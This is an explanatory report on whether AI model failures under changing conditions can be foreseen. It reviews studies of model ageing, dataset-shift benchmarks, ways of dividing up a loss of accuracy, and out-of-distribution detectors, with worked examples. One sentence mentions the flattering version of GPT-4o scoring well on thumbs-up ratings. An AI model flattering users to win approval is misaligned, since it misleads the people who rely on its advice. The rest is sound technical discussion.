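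Early evidence suggested that people would find language models hard to predict. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) covers several generations of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models. The newer models were more accurate overall but still made mistakes on questions that people considered easy, so there was no level of difficulty below which users could safely stop checking. The newer models were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where older ones had avoided the question. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

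Those models are now several generations old, and assessors can use more than a person's sense of difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which shares several researchers with the earlier work, rated test questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge each one required. Assessors using these ratings predicted whether a given model would answer correctly better than assessors trained directly on the text of the questions, especially on kinds of task they had not seen before. This is encouraging for models without a fixed domain, though exam questions are tidier than what users ask.

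An assessor predicts from a record of past tasks, and its own deployment environment can shift away from that record. For example, users who learn that a model is good at contracts may bring it harder ones. The system it assesses can also change. On one set of recent references in *HALLMARK*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.0% of genuine papers in one run and 18.6% in a later one, and the paper mentions drift in the service used to access the models. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, and an assessor fitted to one version might have been wrong about the next.

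Performance also depends on the harness. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built with other public games in mind. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Before the test's launch, its designer, ARC Prize, expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, but with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer than the typical person on 96% of levels.

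An assessor also needs a definition of success. Success is fairly clear for a theorem or a car journey, but many people ask language models for advice on questions with no agreed right answer. If OpenAI had trained an assessor on thumbs-up ratings in April 2025, the assessor would have correctly predicted that the flattering version of GPT-4o would do well by that measure.

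## Measured shift across many datasets, and detectors of it

Google Flu Trends, Michigan's sepsis alarm and Waymo's flooded cars are well known because something went wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often models fail when conditions change. Researchers have tested many models on many datasets to get a more representative answer. Most of the large comparisons date from 2021 to 2023 and tested older types of model, many of which banks and hospitals still use.

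### Models that aged on steady-looking data

For *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) chose data that looked stable. They collected 32 datasets on the weather in Basel, waiting times at hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. None contained an abrupt change in the quantity the model had to predict. They paired each dataset with four common types of model, from a linear regression to a neural network, and made sure that all 128 combinations predicted well at first.

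In 20,000 simulated deployments, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the frozen model on data from a later date. They measured ageing by the ratio

E_rel = MSE(t₀ + age) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE(t₀) is the model's mean squared error when it was new. Quality declined with age in 91% of the combinations. Some models got slowly worse, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In a third group the typical error stayed low but the gap between good and bad predictions widened, which a manager who watched only the typical error would miss.

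Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data can trigger ageing but cannot fully explain it, because one type of model sometimes stayed accurate on data where another became less accurate. But a frozen model always gives the same output for the same input, so its average error cannot change unless the inputs or outcomes do. Something in these datasets must have shifted, even if a graph of past outcomes looked steady.

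The study is better evidence that the same shift can make one model's predictions useless without harming another's. Suppose a stock rises from $100 to $200. A random forest averages outcomes from its training year, so it can never predict a price above the highest one in its training data. A linear regression fitted to predict that tomorrow's price will be close to today's will work as well as before.

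The 91% is the share of combinations that declined, not the amount of accuracy they lost. *Dyport*, which tests models that predict undiscovered links between biomedical concepts, also found a steady decline. It trained every model on data up to 2015, and all of them did gradually worse on tests from 2016 to 2022.

### Later years and new places

*Wild-Time* (2022) compares accuracy in the training period with accuracy in later years on six tasks, in fields such as news and healthcare, and finds a large gap on all six. It also tests 13 approaches, including several meant to make models robust or let them keep learning, and finds that none is consistently more robust over time than ordinary training.

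WILDS, a collection of datasets that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published in 2021, covers shifts between places as well as over time. One task is to recognise tumours in tissue slides. Ordinary models were right about 93% of the time on slides from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but only about 70% of the time on slides from a new hospital.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that such losses follow a regular pattern across many models, with accuracy in new conditions closely following accuracy in the old ones. This held for satellite and wildlife photographs from WILDS, regardless of model type, amount of training data or length of training. The pattern was more precise than theories such as the Ben-David bound would suggest.

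Three models might score 80%, 85% and 90% in their training environment and 60%, 68% and 76% in a new one. A buyer who picks the model with the highest score in the training environment also gets the best one for the new environment. But the buyer cannot tell beforehand that 90% will become 76%, because the same model might score 88% or 50% in a different environment. The consistent ranking helps people choose between models, but a regulator cannot use it to decide whether to permit any of them.

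The relation also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it was weaker for the tumour slides and for some artificial distortions of small photographs. Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2022 that it can reverse on real data, so that models which do better on data like their training data do worse on shifted data. In 2025 Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued that many benchmarks leave out shifts that would break the shortcuts models rely on. If so, the finding that special training methods rarely beat ordinary ones may partly reflect which shifts the benchmarks include.

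### Tables of people and loans

Many consequential models work on tables of facts about people, such as loan applications and medical records. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no predictions, training on some groups of people or institutions and testing on others. The table gives the loss for a well-tuned model built from decision trees.

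| Prediction | What differed in the test | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil answers the next question correctly | School | 34.49 |
| Borrower repays a home equity loan | Outside estimate of the borrower's risk | 22.58 |
| Patient develops sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.05 |
| Person voted in a presidential election | Region | 2.58 |
| Worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.25 |

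These figures do not measure how often shift is harmless, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant loss of accuracy. No method removed the loss. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between accuracy in familiar and new conditions, but mainly by being less accurate in familiar ones.

The study also gives evidence on whether the size of a shift predicts the loss of accuracy. The researchers measured changes in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and answers, and in the share of "yes" answers. Only the change in the share of "yes" answers was clearly related to the loss. The correlation was about 0.7, so it accounted for about half of the variation. Combined with accuracy in familiar conditions, it accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy under shift, but the researchers fitted that formula to these 15 tasks after seeing the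 results and did not test it as a forecast.

Part of the relation may come from how accuracy is calculated. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that always answers "no" is 90% accurate. At a hospital where half the patients have it, the same model is 50% accurate. The share of "yes" answers also does not identify the cause of a shift. At the hypothetical bank, the default rate rose both when the mix of applicants changed and when the bankruptcy law changed.

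*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tried to separate the causes by examining five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. It found that concept shift was the most common kind. Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between concept shift and the size of the loss. The two findings are in some tension, but the studies used different datasets and measures, and neither gives a rate for tabular data in general.

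*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) explains why shifts in tables may differ from shifts in pictures. People label a photograph of a cat the same way everywhere, so shifts in pictures are mostly covariate shifts. Tables leave out facts that affect the answer. For example, two workers with the same age, job and education may earn different amounts in two states because of local wages, which the table does not record. The study tested 7,650 moves of a model from one place to another. Models that used a language model to encode each row were not reliably more robust, but they adapted well with as few as 32 labelled examples from the new place.

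Newer models have not removed the problem. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) found that TabPFN v2, a pre-trained model for tables, suited small tasks with covariate shift, but decision-tree models remained the better general choice when conditions change.

### Dividing a loss between its causes

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents a way to divide a loss of accuracy among three causes: more frequent inputs that are difficult but familiar, a changed relation between inputs and answers, and inputs that were rare or absent in training.

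Suppose a model predicts who has a job. In its home state, 20% of people are students, and the model misclassifies 30% of students and 10% of everyone else, for an overall error of 14%. In a new state, half the people are students, and it misclassifies 40% of them and still 10% of everyone else, so the overall error is 25%. With the old error rates and the new mix, the error would have been 20%. On this calculation, the mix accounts for six of the 11 extra points, and the changed relation between people's characteristics and employment accounts for the other five.

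However, this split depends on the order of the steps. Applying the new error rates to the old mix gives 16%, attributing only two points to the changed relation and nine to the mix. The method avoids this by comparing the old and new error rates on a blend of inputs common in both places.

Developers can use this division to judge whether reweighting old data may be enough or whether they need to add a missing variable or collect new data. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides statistical tests that measure each kind of shift on a comparable scale. Testing whether the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed requires correct answers from the new environment, so such a test can explain a loss in performance but cannot predict one before deployment.

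*MetaShift* (2022) provides 12,868 sets of photographs and a score for the distance between any two sets. Researchers can use it to increase a shift gradually and measure how a model's accuracy changes. But the score only compares existing sets, so it doesn't help predict what a camera will photograph next year.

### Foreseeing the shift

A rule restricting where a model may be used requires someone to recognise an unsuitable environment before the model is deployed there. None of these benchmarks tested whether people can do this. The researchers already had data from both the training and deployment environments, and some chose their tasks because accuracy had fallen between the two. In a direct test, inspectors would rate many environments for predictability, and researchers would later compare those ratings with the models' errors. Without such a study, there is little evidence for or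 against the central assumption of the predictability criterion.

Vela and colleagues came closest to testing whether inspection can predict how models age. An inspector who looked at graphs of their 32 datasets would probably have called them all stable, yet most of the models aged. This is evidence against judging stability from a graph of past outcomes. Inspection may still be useful, because the study included no unstable-looking datasets for comparison, and models might have aged much faster on those.

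Developers can at least test how much a particular change would worsen a model's performance. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes a way to do this with existing data. The developers specify what may change, such as how often doctors order a blood test, and what must stay fixed, such as the distribution of patients' ages. An algorithm then looks for the subset of the data, of a chosen size, on which the model does worst while the fixed distributions stay the same.

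Suppose half the patients in every age group have had the blood test, and the model is wrong about 5% of them and 20% of the rest. Its average error is 12.5%. The worst 60% of each age group contains everyone without the test and a few with it, and the error there is

(0.5 × 20% + 0.1 × 5%) / 0.6 = 17.5%.

A hospital that orders the test for only one patient in six could expect this error, if nothing else differs. The method cannot cover situations that never occur in the data. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that an emergency department's records may not contain the events of an intensive care unit. The method also does not estimate how likely the change is, so somebody still has to think of the change and judge whether it will happen.

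### How a shift detector works

Another version of the criterion avoids forecasting. Operators may use a model widely, but must withdraw it when a shift detector finds that current inputs differ from the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review a large number of detectors. A typical one works like this:

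1. The developers choose a score that should be high for unfamiliar inputs.
2. They calculate it for normal examples that they kept out of training.
3. They set a threshold, for instance the value that only 5% of those normal examples exceed.
4. During use, the detector scores each new input and raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold.
5. A person or a simpler backup system takes over, or the operator investigates.

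One common score uses the model's own confidence. A neural network that chooses between several answers calculates a raw score z for each and turns these into proportions that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ).

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the leading answer 94% confidence, while 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 give it only 40%. The detector treats low confidence in the leading answer as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. It can miss unfamiliar inputs because the network has to divide 100% between the answers it was trained to give. A network trained only on cats and dogs may label a teapot "dog" with 99% confidence.

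Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. For two measurements a and b, expressed in standard deviations from their averages, a standard formula is

distance² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is their usual correlation. Suppose temperature and pulse have a correlation of 0.8. A patient with both at 2 standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1, but one with a high temperature and an equally low pulse has a distance of 6.3. A monitor that checked each range separately, like the one proposed for aircraft, would treat these two patients alike.

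A third kind of detector learns to compress and rebuild normal data, so an input it rebuilds badly is probably unusual. No score is best everywhere. In one comparison that Hodge and colleagues cite, simple confidence did best overall, but the ranking varied between datasets and models.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of shifted inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, and one input in 1,000 is shifted. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are shifted and the detector catches 950 of them. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 normal inputs. The share of correct alarms is

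950 / (950 + 49,950) = 1.9%,

or about one in 54. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one normal input in 1,000.

Withdrawing the model at every alarm would then achieve little. If the model errs on 2% of normal inputs and 30% of shifted ones, it errs on 2.5% of the flagged inputs, and the operator might replace it with something worse. In practice, the falsely flagged inputs are often harder than average, so the alarms are somewhat more useful than in this example.

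The same detector becomes much more informative when many inputs shift at once:

| Share of inputs that are shifted | Alarms per 1,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 | 2% |
| 3% | 77 | 37% |
| 10% | 140 | 68% |
| 50% | 500 | 95% |

An operator can therefore learn more from the number of alarms than from any single one. If inputs are independent, the count in normal conditions would usually fall between about 37 and 65 per 1,000. A count of 77 would be a strong sign of change, even though most of the alarms would still be false. Counting alarms works for a hospital whose mix of patients changes over several weeks, but a car that meets a flooded road cannot wait for another 999 inputs.

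### Testing a group of inputs for lost accuracy

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether a model's accuracy has fallen on a group of inputs, not just whether the inputs are unfamiliar. The test doesn't need labelled data from the deployment environment.

The developers start with labelled examples that they didn't use for training or testing. For each example, they record whether the model was right, along with 12 signals from the model, such as its confidence and the gap between its top two answers. They then fit a simple regression that uses the signals to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The filter averages these estimates over the developers' test data and over a sample of the user's unlabelled data, then compares the two averages.

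The test starts from the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than a permitted margin. It returns "suitable" only if the data make that unlikely, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose the margin is 5 points, the estimates average 85% on the test data and 83% on the user's data, and individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 1,000 inputs from each dataset, the result is "suitable". If the user supplies only 50 inputs, the same averages give "inconclusive".

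Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three WILDS datasets with a margin of zero. Its decisions were correct in 91.9% of experiments with shifted satellite photographs and 97.5% of those with shifted images of cells. In about 8,400 of the satellite experiments, the model's accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, and the filter never approved the model. It sometimes approved models with smaller drops in accuracy, and it failed to approve some that were slightly more accurate on the user's data.

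The satellite results come from nearly 29,000 experiments that used different combinations of the same 46 groups of photographs and three trained models, so they are much weaker evidence than 29,000 separate deployments would be.

The filter's guarantee depends on the user's sample being representative, nobody tampering with it, and the estimated probabilities remaining accurate in the new place. Suppose these probabilities average 85% on the test data, where the true accuracy is 80%, and 72% on the user's data, where it is 60%. The filter would measure a fall of 13 points when the real fall is 20, so with a margin of 15 it would wrongly approve the model. Pouget and colleagues propose using a small labelled sample from the user to correct the margin, which here would become 15 + 5 − 12 = 8 points. Their main experiments did not use this correction.

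The filter is designed for covariate shift, so it would keep approving the earlier spam model for the user who regards newsletters as spam. It also tests average accuracy, so its designers do not offer it for uses where a single error could be catastrophic.

### Shifts that no detector can find

Better scores would not remove this blind spot. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that any set of inputs has in the old environment and in the new one. The inputs that trigger an alarm are one such set, so for any detector

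chance of an alarm after the shift ≤ false-alarm rate + D.

In a pure concept shift, the input distribution does not change, so D is zero. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate then raises an alarm at most 5% of the time, however many unlabelled inputs it examines.

The formula also shows why testing inputs in groups helps with other shifts. If 3% of inputs are of a new kind, D for a single input is at most 0.03, so the chance of an alarm can rise from 5% to at most 8%. For a group of 1,000 inputs, D can be close to 1, so a test on the whole group may be almost certain to detect the shift.

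A large D is still not enough, because developers must choose which inputs to flag before they know what the shift will be. Suppose a new clinic treats only one unusual group of patients. A detector that accepts 95% of normal inputs will accept every patient there if the group's records fall within that 95%. Lily Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that no method is guaranteed to do better than chance without assumptions about which shifts matter. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved related impossibility results in 2022, along with conditions under which a detector can learn its task. A safety engineer can therefore reasonably ask a supplier which shifts the detector is meant to find, and test it on those.

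### Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe ones

Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. An unfamiliar input may be harmless. They cite a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is new to the robot but does not change where the walls are, so a detector that stopped it there would make it useless without making it safer. A familiar input can also be dangerous if the model learned that part of its task badly.

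Test scores for detectors, like those for models, depend on which unfamiliar examples the testers chose. Detectors are much better at recognising inputs that are very different from the training data than inputs that differ slightly but in an important way.

In their review, Hodge and colleagues ask developers to set measurable targets, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, and to weigh false alarms and missed shifts by their consequences. Missed shifts are usually worse in a safety-critical system, but too many false alarms slow the system down and lead its operators to ignore the detector. Speed also matters, but few of the papers they reviewed report how long a detector takes to run. Fewer still give the longest time it could take, which an engineer needs to know if a car has half a second to brake.

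A correct alarm must also be followed by a good response. The car swept away in San Antonio had detected the water but did not respond well. Withdrawing a model is simplest where people can do without it for a while, as doctors in Michigan could. If the model driving a car is withdrawn on a freeway, other software still has to steer the car to the roadside.
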